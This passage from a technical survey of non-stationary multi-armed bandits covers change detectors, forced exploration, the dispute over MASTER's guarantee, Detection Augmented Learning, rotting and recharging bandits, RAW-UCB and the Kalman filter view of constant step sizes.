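With a long record before the change, the first factor is close to m, so the score reaches a threshold of 12 after about 24 new rewards when the shift equals σ and about 2,400 when it is a tenth of σ. The first factor is always smaller than k, so if the arm had given fewer than 24 rewards before a shift of size σ, the score would stay below 12 however many rewards followed. Guarantees for these methods therefore usually assume that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect enough rewards between them.

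### Watching the arms the learner has dropped

A detector, like any estimate, gets data only from the arms the learner pulls, so it can quickly detect when the most-pulled arm gets worse but not when a rarely pulled arm improves. In the earlier example, a detector added to UCB1 might get its first new reward from the worse arm only after 13,000 rounds, and if rewards are noisy, that reward could be low by chance.

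Most detection methods therefore use forced exploration, trying every arm on a schedule regardless of the current estimates. Cao and colleagues call it crucial to their algorithm.

The right amount follows from balancing two losses. Suppose the learner spends a fraction α of its rounds on forced exploration, divided equally among K arms, and the detector needs m rewards from an arm after a change. Each arm gets one forced try every K/α rounds, so the delay is about Km/α rounds. If a wrong pull loses at most 1, forced exploration loses at most αT over the run and Υ breakpoints lose at most ΥKm/α. The sum is smallest at

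α = √(ΥKm/T),

where it equals 2√(ΥKmT). With two arms, four breakpoints, 50,000 rounds and m = 25, the learner should spend 6.3% of its rounds this way. Each arm then gets a forced try every 32 rounds, and the delay is about 790 rounds. A detector thus leads to the same √(ΥT) growth as a well-tuned window, and the best α, like the best window, depends on the number of breakpoints.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* proves that no better detector can avoid this loss. It considers a learner that knows almost everything about the problem. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 0.25, with no noise. At some unknown round, the second arm may jump to 0.75 and stay there. A single pull of the second arm after the jump reveals the change, so the learner only has to decide when to check that arm.

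Suppose the learner tries the second arm with probability p in each round until it sees 0.75. Over a million rounds with p = 0.001, it loses 250 if nothing changes and at most about 500 if the arm improves. With p = 0.00004, it loses only 10 if nothing changes, but it takes 25,000 rounds on average to find an improvement, and the loss can reach about 6,260. The paper proves that such random checks are within a constant factor of the best possible tradeoff between the two losses. Garivier and Moulines's conclusion, that a rule with very low regret when nothing changes must do badly after some change, therefore holds even without noise, where the loss comes only from not checking the second arm.

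### From CUSUM-UCB to methods that need no count of changes

Researchers had used change detectors to restart UCB rules since at least 2007, but without a bound on regret. Liu, Lee and Shroff gave one for CUSUM-UCB in *A Change-Detection Based Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2018). CUSUM-UCB uses the cumulative-sum test that E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

CUSUM-UCB averages an arm's first M rewards to get a reference level u. It then keeps two running totals for the arm, one for increases and one for decreases. After each reward y it updates the total for decreases by

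g ← max(0, g + u − y − ε),

and it signals when g reaches a threshold h. The small allowance ε makes the total drift downwards while the mean stays at u. With u = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the average step is −0.1 before a change and +0.5 after the mean drops to 0.2. For h = 20, the bound on the expected delay is then 21/0.5 = 42 rewards. Raising h lengthens the delay in proportion, while the bound on false alarms falls exponentially. A threshold proportional to log(T/Υ) is therefore enough.

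When the detector signals a change in an arm, CUSUM-UCB resets only that arm. In each round it pulls a random arm with probability α and otherwise follows the UCB rule. With the best settings, its regret is of order √(ΥT log(T/Υ)) if the gaps between arms stay fixed.

The designer needs the run length and the number of breakpoints to use the formulas for h and α. The proof also assumes rewards of 0 or 1, breakpoints more than KM rounds apart, and a known ε such that every change is at least 3ε.

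Liu and colleagues tested the method on click data for news articles on Yahoo's front page, fitting each regret curve to a power of time. With five articles, the exponent was 0.69 for CUSUM-UCB and 1 for the forgetting rules D-UCB and SW-UCB, whose regret therefore grew in proportion to time. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB rose to 0.85. That test used M = 100 and had 216 breakpoints in two million rounds, an average of one every 9,300 rounds, while the proof requires at least 10,000 rounds between breakpoints. These results are encouraging for cases where the proof's assumptions are violated, but the experimenters chose M and ε using prior knowledge of the data and used the breakpoint count to help set h and α.

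M-UCB, the algorithm of Cao and colleagues, uses a simpler test that works for any bounded rewards. It takes the last w rewards from an arm, sums the older half and the newer half, and signals a change if the sums differ by more than a threshold. M-UCB then resets all arms. To force exploration, it pulls each arm once at the start of a fixed cycle and follows UCB for the rest.

Its regret is of order √(MKT log T), where M here is the number of segments between breakpoints, but this guarantee holds only under strict conditions. With two arms and 50,000 rounds, the window must contain about 270/δ² rewards, where δ is the size of the change, so a change of 0.6 requires about 750 rewards. If each arm gets a forced try every 32 rounds, breakpoints must be at least 24,000 rounds apart, which is about half the run. Cao and colleagues state that the algorithm also works when these conditions fail,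 and in their experiments on Yahoo data its regret was at most half that of the best competing method.

Later methods, called prior-free, do not require knowledge of the number of breakpoints Υ. Peter Auer, Pratik Gajane and Ronald Ortner's AdSwitch (2019) drops arms that look worse and re-examines them at random moments, with short checks for large changes and longer ones for small changes. Its regret is of order √(ΥKT), up to logarithms. Lilian Besson, Emilie Kaufmann, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and Julien Seznec's GLR-klUCB (2022) combines the GLR test with a refined UCB rule and does not require knowledge of how large the changes are. Its guarantee covers only problems whose changes are easy enough to detect, but Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, report that GLR-klUCB performs much better than AdSwitch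 in practice.

Forced exploration can use the number of restarts so far in place of the breakpoint count. If α grows with the square root of that number, the learner explores little when it has found few changes and more as it finds others.

### Changes that do not call for a restart

A detector that restarts the learner after every change will sometimes do so unnecessarily. Suppose arm A has a mean of 0.9 and arm B's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A is still the better arm, so the learner should keep pulling it. If the detector resets both arms, the usual UCB1 bound allows up to about 430 of new regret over 50,000 rounds, while ignoring the change would lose nothing.

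Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe addressed this in 2022 with the idea of a significant shift. Roughly, an arm stops being safe once the reward lost by playing it over some interval of n rounds exceeds √(Kn), which is about what any learner would lose while finding the best of K arms. A significant shift occurs only when every arm has become unsafe since the last significant shift, so a change in which arm is best may not count. With two arms, if B overtakes A by 0.01, staying with A loses 0.01 per round, and the total loss exceeds √(2n) only after 20,000 rounds. Until then, a restart would probably lose more reward than it saved.

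Suk and Kpotufe's method does not need the number of significant shifts as input, and its regret grows with the square root of that number. When an environment has hundreds of breakpoints but only a handful of significant shifts, this bound is much smaller than one that counts every breakpoint.

### MASTER and its claimed guarantee

Each of these methods applies to a particular kind of bandit problem. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo, 2021) proposed a general method called MASTER, which adapts an existing algorithm for fixed conditions to changing ones. It applies to ordinary bandits, bandits whose options have features or contexts, and several forms of multi-step reinforcement learning.

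MASTER tests whether the existing algorithm still meets its own performance guarantee, rather than whether an arm's rewards have changed. In every round, the algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, such as the highest UCB index. When conditions are nearly fixed, two requirements should hold with high probability. The estimate should not fall below the best mean reward by more than a small allowance for drift. The average gap between the estimates and the rewards received over t rounds should also stay below a known tolerance s(t), which shrinks roughly like 1/√t. If either requirement is violated by a wide margin, conditions must have changed.

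A single running copy of the algorithm could miss an improvement in an arm it rarely plays, so MASTER starts additional copies at random. It works in blocks whose length is a power of 2, and one copy spans each block. Shorter copies can start at regular intervals within the block, each with probability s(block length)/s(copy length). For example, if s(t) is proportional to 1/√t, a 16-round copy has 64 possible starting times in a block of 1,024 rounds and starts at each with probability 1/8, so about eight such copies start. In each round, the shortest copy covering that round chooses the action, and the others pause.

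MASTER restarts when either of two tests finds a large enough difference. Test 1 runs whenever a copy finishes and compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. If a new copy averages 0.85 per round and an older copy's optimistic estimate was 0.6, some arm has probably improved. Test 2 compares the optimistic estimates with the rewards received since the block began, which detects when the learner earns much less than it should. The randomly scheduled copies provide forced exploration. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and long copies detect small changes.

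The claimed guarantee, for L segments and total variation V, was dynamic regret of the order of the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, up to logarithmic factors. Even a learner given L and V in advance cannot improve on these orders, and MASTER is given neither. The guarantee covered all the applications except multi-step problems without a fixed end, where MASTER still needed advance knowledge to reach the best rate.

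### Two objections to MASTER

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli's 2024 paper starts from the size of the thresholds. To keep false alarms rare, MASTER multiplies the tolerance by 6(log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ), where δ is again a small error probability. Test 1 then requires a difference of nine times the enlarged tolerance. But the rewards and estimates all lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1. Since s(t) is at least 1/√t, even the longest possible copy can trigger Test 1 only if

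54 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T ≤ 1.

For a million rounds the left side is 15.6, even with δ = 1, which provides no protection against error. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds, so Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that detection cannot work in shorter runs. Test 2 has a multiplier of three instead of nine, and by the same calculation its limit is about 80 million rounds. The 1.24 billion limit matters more for outdated estimates of neglected arms, because Test 1 is the test that detects when such an arm has improved.

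In realistic settings, MASTER needs even more rounds to be able to detect a change. With the tolerance that Wei and Luo propose for ordinary bandits, a two-armed problem must last at least 143 billion rounds. Without detection, MASTER only starts copies and new blocks on its random schedule, so it behaves like a method that restarts at random.

The regret bound has a similar problem. With its constants included, it is at least

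24 (log₂T + 1) ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T).

For a million rounds, the bound is about 1.4 billion, although no learner can lose more than a million. The bound is not useful until the number of rounds, T, exceeds about 4 × 10¹⁴.

Anyone can check this arithmetic from the published formulas, and it seems decisive for MASTER as written. It does not rule out testing for violated regret bounds. Lowering the thresholds might produce a working detector, but the proof of the guarantee would no longer apply.

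The other objection concerns the proof itself and is harder to judge. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), a paper on detection in multi-step problems, reports an error in Lemma 17 of Wei and Luo's paper. The lemma is meant to show that a fresh copy of suitable length will start soon after a change. It assumes that, given that the block is still running, a copy starts at each possible time independently and with a known probability. But a block ends when a test signals, which depends on which copies have started. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that conditioning on the block still running therefore changes the probability and makes the starts dependent on each other. They think dropping the condition would not help, because after an early restart the new block's starting times need not match the old one's. They doubt the proof can be repaired easily and consider the regret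 bound invalid unless someone finds a completely different proof.

That conclusion may be too strong. Whether a block is still running when a round begins depends only on earlier rounds, and MASTER tosses the coin for a copy starting in that round independently of the coins for earlier copies. Conditioning only on the block still running should therefore leave the coin's probability unchanged. The lemma also conditions on an event that involves the estimate of whichever copy is active in that round, and this could change the coin's probability. That gap looks narrower, and a modified argument might close it. Even a real error would leave the theorem unproven without showing that it is false.

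The critics also have a stake because they developed competing methods. DARLING is their alternative to MASTER for multi-step problems, and its three authors, including Venugopal Veeravalli, worked with Subhonmesh Bose to develop Detection Augmented Learning, a rival to MASTER for bandits. The 2026 paper on Detection Augmented Learning treats the error in MASTER's proof as established.

### Detection Augmented Learning

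Like MASTER, Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) is designed to upgrade an existing algorithm, but it tests the rewards directly. It has three interchangeable parts: a bandit algorithm for fixed conditions, a change detector, and a schedule of forced exploration. The learner follows the bandit algorithm except in the forced rounds. When the detector signals a change, DAL resets the algorithm and clears the detector's records. The detector can be the GLR test or the related generalized Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds up the exponentials of the scores for all splits instead of using only the highest score.

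Forced exploration covers only a small set of actions, chosen so that any change affects at least one of them. In a linear bandit, an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its features, with weights unknown to the learner. With 100 actions and 10 features, ten suitably chosen actions are enough, because any change in the weights that affects some action's mean reward also changes the mean reward of at least one of the ten. When the learner chooses several items at once and sees only their total reward, one item's reward can rise and another's fall by the same amount without changing the total, so the set must include combinations that contain one of the items but not the other.

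Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DAL has about the same regret as the chosen algorithm would have if it were restarted at every true breakpoint, plus a term of order √(N(Υ + 1)T) for forced exploration and detection delay, where N is the number of actions in the small set. DAL needs no information about the number, size or timing of the changes. But the guarantee holds only if every change noticeably shifts the mean reward of some monitored action and the breakpoints are far enough apart for the detector to collect enough rewards before and after each one.

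How far apart follows from the exploration rate in the theorem, which after k − 1 restarts is

α = √(kN) / (2√T (ln T)²).

For the linear bandit above and 50,000 rounds, the initial rate is about 0.00006, and one cycle through the ten actions takes about 166,000 rounds. The theorem requires at least one full cycle before the first breakpoint, so it cannot cover a 50,000-round run that contains a change. By the same formula, T must exceed about 1.7 million rounds for the theorem to apply to this problem, and more if the detector needs several rewards from each action. This minimum is far below the 1.24 billion rounds at which MASTER's Test 1 can first signal, and DAL's detector can signal in much shorter runs. But at ordinary run lengths, the evidence for DAL also comes from experiments.

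Those experiments cover nine kinds of bandit problem, with results averaged over 15 runs of 50,000 rounds. In three conditions, breakpoints arrive at random, on average about every 76, 660 or 5,700 rounds. In a fourth, the rewards drift steadily from one set of values to another. DAL had lower regret than the competing methods in every condition, including some that received information about the changes. Its advantage was largest when the environment stayed fixed for long periods. When breakpoints were frequent, it missed more changes and its advantage narrowed. It also had the best or nearly the best results on nine real datasets, including data on clicks, stock prices and clinical trials.

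Unlike the version in the theorem, the version in these experiments also gives the detector the rewards from the algorithm's own choices when the number of actions is finite. If the forced exploration followed the printed formula, these choices must have supplied almost all the evidence in the linear problem. That may be enough there, because a change in the weights alters the rewards of nearly all actions, including the one the algorithm currently prefers. It would not be enough in a plain bandit, where a rarely chosen arm can improve while the others stay the same. The nine problems do not include a plain bandit.

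A separate test on linear bandits shows how much the detector misses when it relies on forced exploration alone. The test compared a fixed rotation through the ten actions with a rule that favours actions whose rewards already show some evidence of change. The average delay was 1,624 rounds, so exploration must have been more frequent than the printed formula allows.

| Rounds | Forced exploration | Changes detected | Average delay in rounds | Regret |
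|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | fixed rotation | 5.1 of 9.3 | 1,624 | 3,055 |
| 50,000 | favours signs of change | 6.3 of 9.3 | 1,030 | 3,083 |
| 1,000,000 | fixed rotation | 13.1 of 15.7 | 7,482 | 20,989 |
| 1,000,000 | favours signs of change | 13.9 of 15.7 | 3,288 | 18,320 |

In the shorter runs, the second rule detected more changes and did so faster, but regret was no lower. This may be because some changes did not make the learner's current choice much worse, which would fit Suk and Kpotufe's argument. In the longer runs, faster detection reduced regret by about 13%.

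Under drift there is no single moment of change to detect, and DAL's guarantee does not apply. Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested this case, moving the weights that determine the rewards in a random direction at every round by a distance of up to r. They compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting rule that was given the true amount of variation in each run. For the smallest values of r, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. When drift is slow, conditions are almost fixed over the rounds the learner is using, and DAL restarts only once enough change has built up.

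With faster drift, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three types of problem. In linear bandits this happened once r exceeded about 0.1. The weights there lie within distance 1 of zero, and a random walk with r = 0.1 takes only about 140 rounds to move that far. By the time the detector has collected enough rewards to detect a change, the estimates from the start of the period are already useless, and the estimates the learner makes after restarting soon become useless too. In the second type of problem, where the weights had three times the range, WeightUCB overtook DAL at about r = 1. In the third, WeightUCB's regret came within 3–4% of DAL's but never fell below it.

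## Options whose value changes with use: rotting and recharging bandits

The methods covered so far assume that an arm's rewards can change whether or not the learner pulls it. Bandit researchers call such an arm restless. A news story is restless because readers lose interest in it as the hours pass, even if the website never shows it. A rested arm changes only when the learner pulls it. A song is rested if a listener tires of it only by hearing it, so it is just as appealing after a music service leaves it out of the playlist for a month.

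D-UCB and SW-UCB forget observations as rounds pass, which suits restless arms. A rested arm's estimate doesn't become outdated while the arm goes unplayed, yet D-UCB widens the arm's confidence interval every round. In the earlier two-arm example, with a forgetting factor of 0.995 and a gap of 0.5, D-UCB spent nearly 10% of its rounds on the worse arm. If that arm is rested, the learner loses about 475 in reward over 10,000 rounds by rechecking an arm that cannot have changed since it was last played.

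A rested arm's old rewards go out of date only as the learner pulls the arm again, so their age is better measured in pulls of that arm than in rounds. The constant-step average discounts old rewards by the number of later pulls of the arm.

*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) tested clock-based forgetting on ten rested arms. One arm had a constant mean of zero, and each of the others dropped from +Δ to −Δ after being pulled 1,000 times, with Δ between 0.001 and 10. No setting of D-UCB or SW-UCB worked well. With fast forgetting, the learner kept returning to arms whose means had dropped, and with slow forgetting it reacted too late to the drops.

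### When the highest next reward is the right choice

Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, studied rested arms whose rewards only fall. Their example was paid workers who get worse at a dull task, such as transcribing licence plates, as they repeat it. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, named the problem and added random noise to the rewards. One of their examples is an advertisement that works less well each time the same person sees it.

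Suppose the learner knows in advance what each pull will pay:

| Pull of the arm | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2nd | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3rd | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5th | 0 | 0.2 |

With five rounds to play, the greedy rule pulls whichever arm has the higher next reward. It pulls A for 1.0, B for 0.8, A for 0.7, then B twice for 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 3.6. No plan can earn more, because any plan collects five rewards from the table and the greedy rule collects the five largest. It can always do this because the rewards in each column fall, so a larger reward never comes after a smaller one in the same column.

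A learner that does not know the table can come close. Heidari and colleagues' rule pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm whose latest reward was highest. It finds out that A has dropped below B only by pulling A once more, so in the example it collects 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 3.5. They prove that the rule wastes at most one such pull per arm, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most the number of arms, however long the run.

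The loss here is policy regret, the shortfall against the best sequence of pulls the learner could have made from the start. Dynamic regret is the wrong measure when the learner's own choices change later rewards. Heidari and colleagues show this using an arm that improves with use. In a 1,000-round example, arm B always gives a reward of 0.1, while arm A gives 0.001 on its first pull, 0.002 on its second, and so on up to 1. A learner that always pulls B picks the arm with the higher next reward in every round, so its dynamic regret is zero. Its total reward is 100, while always pulling A would have earned 500.5.

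Rising rewards are harder to handle than declining ones. For rewards that rise with diminishing returns, Heidari and colleagues replace the greedy rule with two forecasts of each arm's total. The low forecast assumes the arm stays at its latest reward, and the high one assumes it keeps rising at its latest rate until it reaches 1. The learner drops an arm once its high forecast is below another arm's low forecast. For any fixed set of reward curves, the average loss per round goes to zero as the run gets longer. The worst case is much harsher when the curves may depend on the length of the run. Blum, Garicano and colleagues, in *Algorithm design and sharper bounds for improving-bandits*, note that with k arms the learner may then fall short of the best possible reward by a factor of order √k, or even k, depending on the kind of algorithm.

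### Windows counted in pulls

If rewards are noisy, an arm's latest reward is a poor estimate of its current value. Levine and colleagues pull every arm M times, then repeatedly pull the arm with the highest average over its last M rewards. M counts pulls, so an arm's estimate doesn't change while the arm isn't being pulled. M grows like T^(2/3) in the number of rounds T, and is about 395 for two arms, 30,000 rounds and the noise level in their simulations. With K arms, the policy regret is at most of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

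The experiments compared a version of the method that does not need to know the run length in advance with UCB1, D-UCB and SW-UCB over 100 runs. In one problem, one arm always gave an average reward of 0.5, and the other gave 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. The new method had lower regret than every competitor in all 100 runs. In two problems with ten gradually declining arms, it had lower regret than each competitor in at least 97 of the 100 runs. The best D-UCB setting found in both of those problems was a forgetting factor of 0.999999, the highest value tried. That corresponds to a memory of a million rounds in a run of 30,000, so D-UCB did best when it forgot almost nothing.

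Levine and colleagues also consider the case where the decline is known to follow one of a few possible curves. The learner can then find the curve that fits an arm's past rewards and use it to predict the next reward, whereas an average of past rewards would lag behind the decline. If the rewards decline towards zero and the curves are different enough, the total expected regret shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

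Like any fixed window, M has to suit changes that the learner cannot foresee. In 2018, Seznec and colleagues proposed FEWA, an algorithm that tries windows of every length. In each round, it first compares the arms by their latest reward and discards those that are worse by more than noise could explain. It then compares the remaining arms by their last two rewards, then their last three, and so on. The margin for noise shrinks as the window grows, so longer windows can reveal smaller differences. When the window is as long as the whole record of some surviving arm, the learner pulls that arm.

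### The smallest of many upper bounds

Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, found a simpler rule, RAW-UCB, which gives each arm the index

min over h of [ average of the last h rewards + σ√(2α ln t / h) ].

Here h runs from 1 to the number of times the learner has pulled the arm, σ measures the noise, and α sets how cautious the learner is. The learner pulls the arm with the highest index.

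The minimum makes sense because an arm's expected reward only declines as it is pulled. For any h, the true mean over the arm's last h pulls is therefore at least as high as the mean of its next reward. Adding an allowance for noise to the observed average over those pulls gives an upper bound that the next mean is unlikely to exceed, and the learner can use the tightest of these bounds.

Take an arm that gave 100 ones and then 20 zeros, with σ = 0.5, α = 1.4 and t = 1,000:

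| Window h | Average | Allowance for noise | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 120 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

The window that covers exactly the rewards since the drop gives the smallest bound, so the index is 0.49. This requires neither a change detector nor a window chosen in advance. If the learner stops pulling the arm, the arm's index rises only with ln t, to 0.57 by round 10,000, so the learner does not keep rechecking it.

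*An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (2024) uses the same minimum for problems with infinitely many arms. The learner pulls one arm until its smallest bound falls below a threshold, then abandons it for good and takes a new one.

### What the rule guarantees

For rested arms, RAW-UCB's policy regret is of order √(KT) up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term proportional to the largest single drop. This is about the same as for rewards that never change. For restless arms that only decline, its regret is of order √(ΥKT) with Υ breakpoints and (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) with a variation budget V, again up to logarithmic factors. Seznec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these orders, even with prior knowledge that rewards only decline. RAW-UCB needs no information about the run length, Υ or V, or about whether the arms are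 rested or restless. AdSwitch does not need Υ either, but the leading term of its regret bound is 56 times larger.

If the gaps between arms are fixed, RAW-UCB's regret grows only like ln T within each period between breakpoints. Garivier and Moulines proved that a rule with such low regret must do badly after some change, but their proof relies on a neglected arm rising to become the best one. This can't happen when rewards only decline, because the ranking then changes only when an arm near the top gets worse, and the learner is already pulling those arms.

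RAW-UCB assumes that rewards never rise, and it never deliberately checks a neglected arm. Seznec and colleagues acknowledge that its worst-case regret would be nearly proportional to T if restless rewards could rise.

No learner can handle a mixture of rested and restless decline either. Suppose a run lasts T = 1,000 rounds. A restless arm pays 0.5 until round 500 and nothing afterwards. A rested arm pays 1 for its first 500 pulls and may then drop to zero. If it drops, the best plan is to pull the restless arm for the first 500 rounds, earning 250, and the rested arm for the last 500, earning another 500. The greedy rule uses up the rested arm first and earns only 500, so it loses a quarter of T even though it is given every arm's current reward.

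But if the rested arm never drops, the greedy rule is right, and each round spent on the restless arm loses 0.5. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart during the first 500 rounds, because the drop would come only after 500 pulls. If it takes the restless arm x times in those rounds, it loses 0.5x when there is no drop and at least 250 − 0.5x when there is. One of these losses is always at least 125, or T/8, the lower bound that Seznec and colleagues prove for every learner.

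### How the adaptive rules performed

Seznec and colleagues compared FEWA with Levine and colleagues' fixed-window method on two arms over 10,000 rounds, averaging 500 runs. One arm had a mean reward of zero, and the other's mean reward dropped from L/2 to −L/2 after 2,500 pulls. The fixed-window method did well only when its window suited L, while FEWA did well for almost all values of L. FEWA needs a lot of computation because it maintains an average for every window length. A version that uses only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on had 22% more regret in the ten-arm test but cut the running time from 2,271 seconds to 7.

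Seznec and colleagues tested RAW-UCB using real click data from Yahoo's front page between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when readers click less as the night goes on. They estimated each article's click rate over time, without forcing it to decline steadily, and simulated the learners on eight such nights. RAW-UCB beat FEWA throughout and beat EXP3.S once they had tuned α, most clearly on nights when one article was far ahead of the rest. A learner with a GLR change detector and no forced exploration did about as well, but it ran about ten times slower and needed the run length in advance.

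These results use a less cautious setting, α = 1.4, than the proofs allow, which is at least 3 or 4 depending on the version. Seznec and colleagues also chose to test on the hours when clicks decline. A daytime test would have been harder for a rule without forced exploration, because some stories catch on late.

### Rewards that recover with rest

A song that a listener is tired of may become enjoyable again after a break. The value of such an arm changes both when the learner pulls it and while the learner leaves it alone. *Recharging Bandits* (Immorlica and Kleinberg, 2018) introduced a model in which the expected payout is an increasing concave function of the time since the learner last played the arm, so each further round of rest adds no more than the round before. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) allows curves that rise and fall. In its example, an online shop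 has just sold someone a television, and showing that customer another one is pointless until the first nears the end of its life.

Greedy choice can now be suboptimal even if the learner knows every reward curve. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1.0 in the first round or if the learner did not play it in the previous round, and 0.5 otherwise. Arm B always gives 0.4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
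|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A 1.0 | A 0.5 | A 0.5 | A 0.5 | A 0.5 | A 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Planning two rounds at a time | A 1.0 | A 0.5 | B 0.4 | A 1.0 | B 0.4 | A 1.0 | 4.3 |

The greedy learner never plays B, because A's reward of 0.5 is higher than B's 0.4. A learner that plans two rounds at a time would play B and then A, for a total reward of 1.4, instead of playing A twice for 1.0. Over a long run, alternating averages 0.7 per round, compared with 0.5 for the greedy rule.

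Faster forgetting would not help the greedy learner. Its recent rewards from A are all 0.5, so any running average converges to 0.5, which is an accurate estimate of A's reward under constant play. To discover that A can give 1.0, the learner has to estimate a separate value for each waiting time.

Treating every combination of arm and waiting time as its own arm would multiply the regret bound by the square root of the number of waiting times, or about 5.5 for 30 waiting times. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder avoid most of this increase by assuming that similar waiting times give similar rewards. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to model how each arm's reward depends on waiting time, so a reward after a five-round wait also improves the estimates for four and six rounds. Their algorithms score every sequence of the next d pulls, play the best one and then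 update the estimated curves. If the curves are smooth and each arm is allowed once per sequence, the regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithms. This regret is averaged over curves drawn from the Gaussian process and measured against the best sequence of d pulls from the learner's current state.

How good that comparison is depends on d, the number of rounds planned at a time. If the best fixed policy repeats every 10 rounds and all arms recover fully within 20, then by Pike-Burke and Grünewälder's bound, optimal planning with d = 120 earns at least about 83% of that policy's reward in a long run. But ten arms allow 10¹²⁰ sequences of that length, so in practice the learner has to plan over much shorter stretches.

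Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai state in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022) that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the learner knows all the curves, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. For concave curves, Immorlica and Kleinberg's method gets within any chosen percentage of the best long-run reward. According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), it solves an easier, relaxed version of the problem, then uses randomness to interleave the arms into a real schedule.

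Papadigenopoulos and colleagues drop the concavity assumption and require only that rest never lowers an arm's reward. They solve a relaxed problem that chooses what fraction of rounds to spend on each arm at each waiting time, and the solution gives nearly every arm a fixed interval between plays. In the example above, it would play A every second round and B in between. With more arms, two may be due in the same round. The schedule built from these intervals earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward in the long run, whereas the previous guarantee for one play per round was 25%.

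When the curves are unknown, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues' learner first explores to estimate them and then commits to the resulting schedule. Its regret against the 63% schedule, not the best one, grows more slowly than T. Committing also assumes that the curves stay fixed. If a listener starts to need longer breaks from a song after exploration ends, the learner keeps playing it at the old interval.

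## The four-armed restless bandit and the Kalman filter

Psychologists who study how people cope with changing rewards often use a restless bandit in which every arm's mean reward changes slightly in every round. *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006) introduced the version that many later studies copy. Fourteen people each chose between four slot machines 300 times in a brain scanner, in two sessions of 150 rounds. They had 1.5 seconds for each choice and then saw how many points, from 1 to 100, they had won. The experimenters told them that their pay would depend on their points, but everyone received £19.

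A machine's payoff is its current mean plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. Between rounds, each mean μ moves independently of the others:

μ ← 0.9836μ + 0.0164 × 50 + a random step with standard deviation 2.8.

The first two terms pull the mean 1.64% of the way towards 50 each round, which stops the random steps from carrying it further and further away. A mean's long-run standard deviation around 50 is about 15.5 points, and half of any distance from 50 disappears in about 42 rounds on average. Because the means never stop moving, no learner's average loss per round can fall to zero, however long the run.

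### Tracking the estimate and its uncertainty

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the exact Bayesian way to track such a process if its settings match the real noise and drift. For each arm it stores an estimate m and the variance v of the error in that estimate. Write σ for the standard deviation of the payoff noise and d for that of the random steps. When the learner pulls an arm and receives reward r, the filter updates that arm by

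κ = v / (v + σ²)

m ← m + κ(r − m)

v ← (1 − κ)v.

The fraction κ, called the gain, is a step size that the filter recalculates at every pull. It is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than a single payoff, and close to 0 when it is much more certain. The other arms' numbers do not change at this point, because the reward carries no information about them. Then the filter allows for one round of drift in every arm, pulled or not:

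m ← λm + (1 − λ) × 50

v ← λ²v + d²,

where λ is 0.9836 in this task.

Suppose the learner's estimate for a machine is 60 with a variance of 15.4, so the estimate is typically off by about 3.9 points, and the machine pays 70. The gain is 15.4/31.4, or 0.49, so the estimate rises to 64.9 and the variance falls to about 7.9. The drift step then raises the variance back to 15.4. If the learner had not pulled the machine, its variance would have risen to 22.8.

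### A constant step size is the filter at rest

In this example, the drift adds back exactly as much variance as the reward removed, so the gain will be the same on the next pull. This resting gain is easiest to find for a pure random walk, which has no pull towards 50. Each reward removes κv from the variance and each round of drift adds d², so at rest κv = d². The definition of κ also gives v = κσ²/(1 − κ). Combining the two gives

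κ²/(1 − κ) = d²/σ²,

and solving for κ, with x = d²/σ²,

κ = (√(x² + 4x) − x) / 2.

In the four-armed task, x is 2.8²/4² = 0.49, so the resting gain is 0.497. Including the pull towards 50 lowers it slightly, to 0.491. For a pure random walk, the filter at rest is therefore the constant-step rule from the start of this report, with a step size that depends only on the ratio of drift to noise:

| Drift d as a multiple of noise σ | Best constant step size |
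|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.7 (the four-armed task) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.83 |

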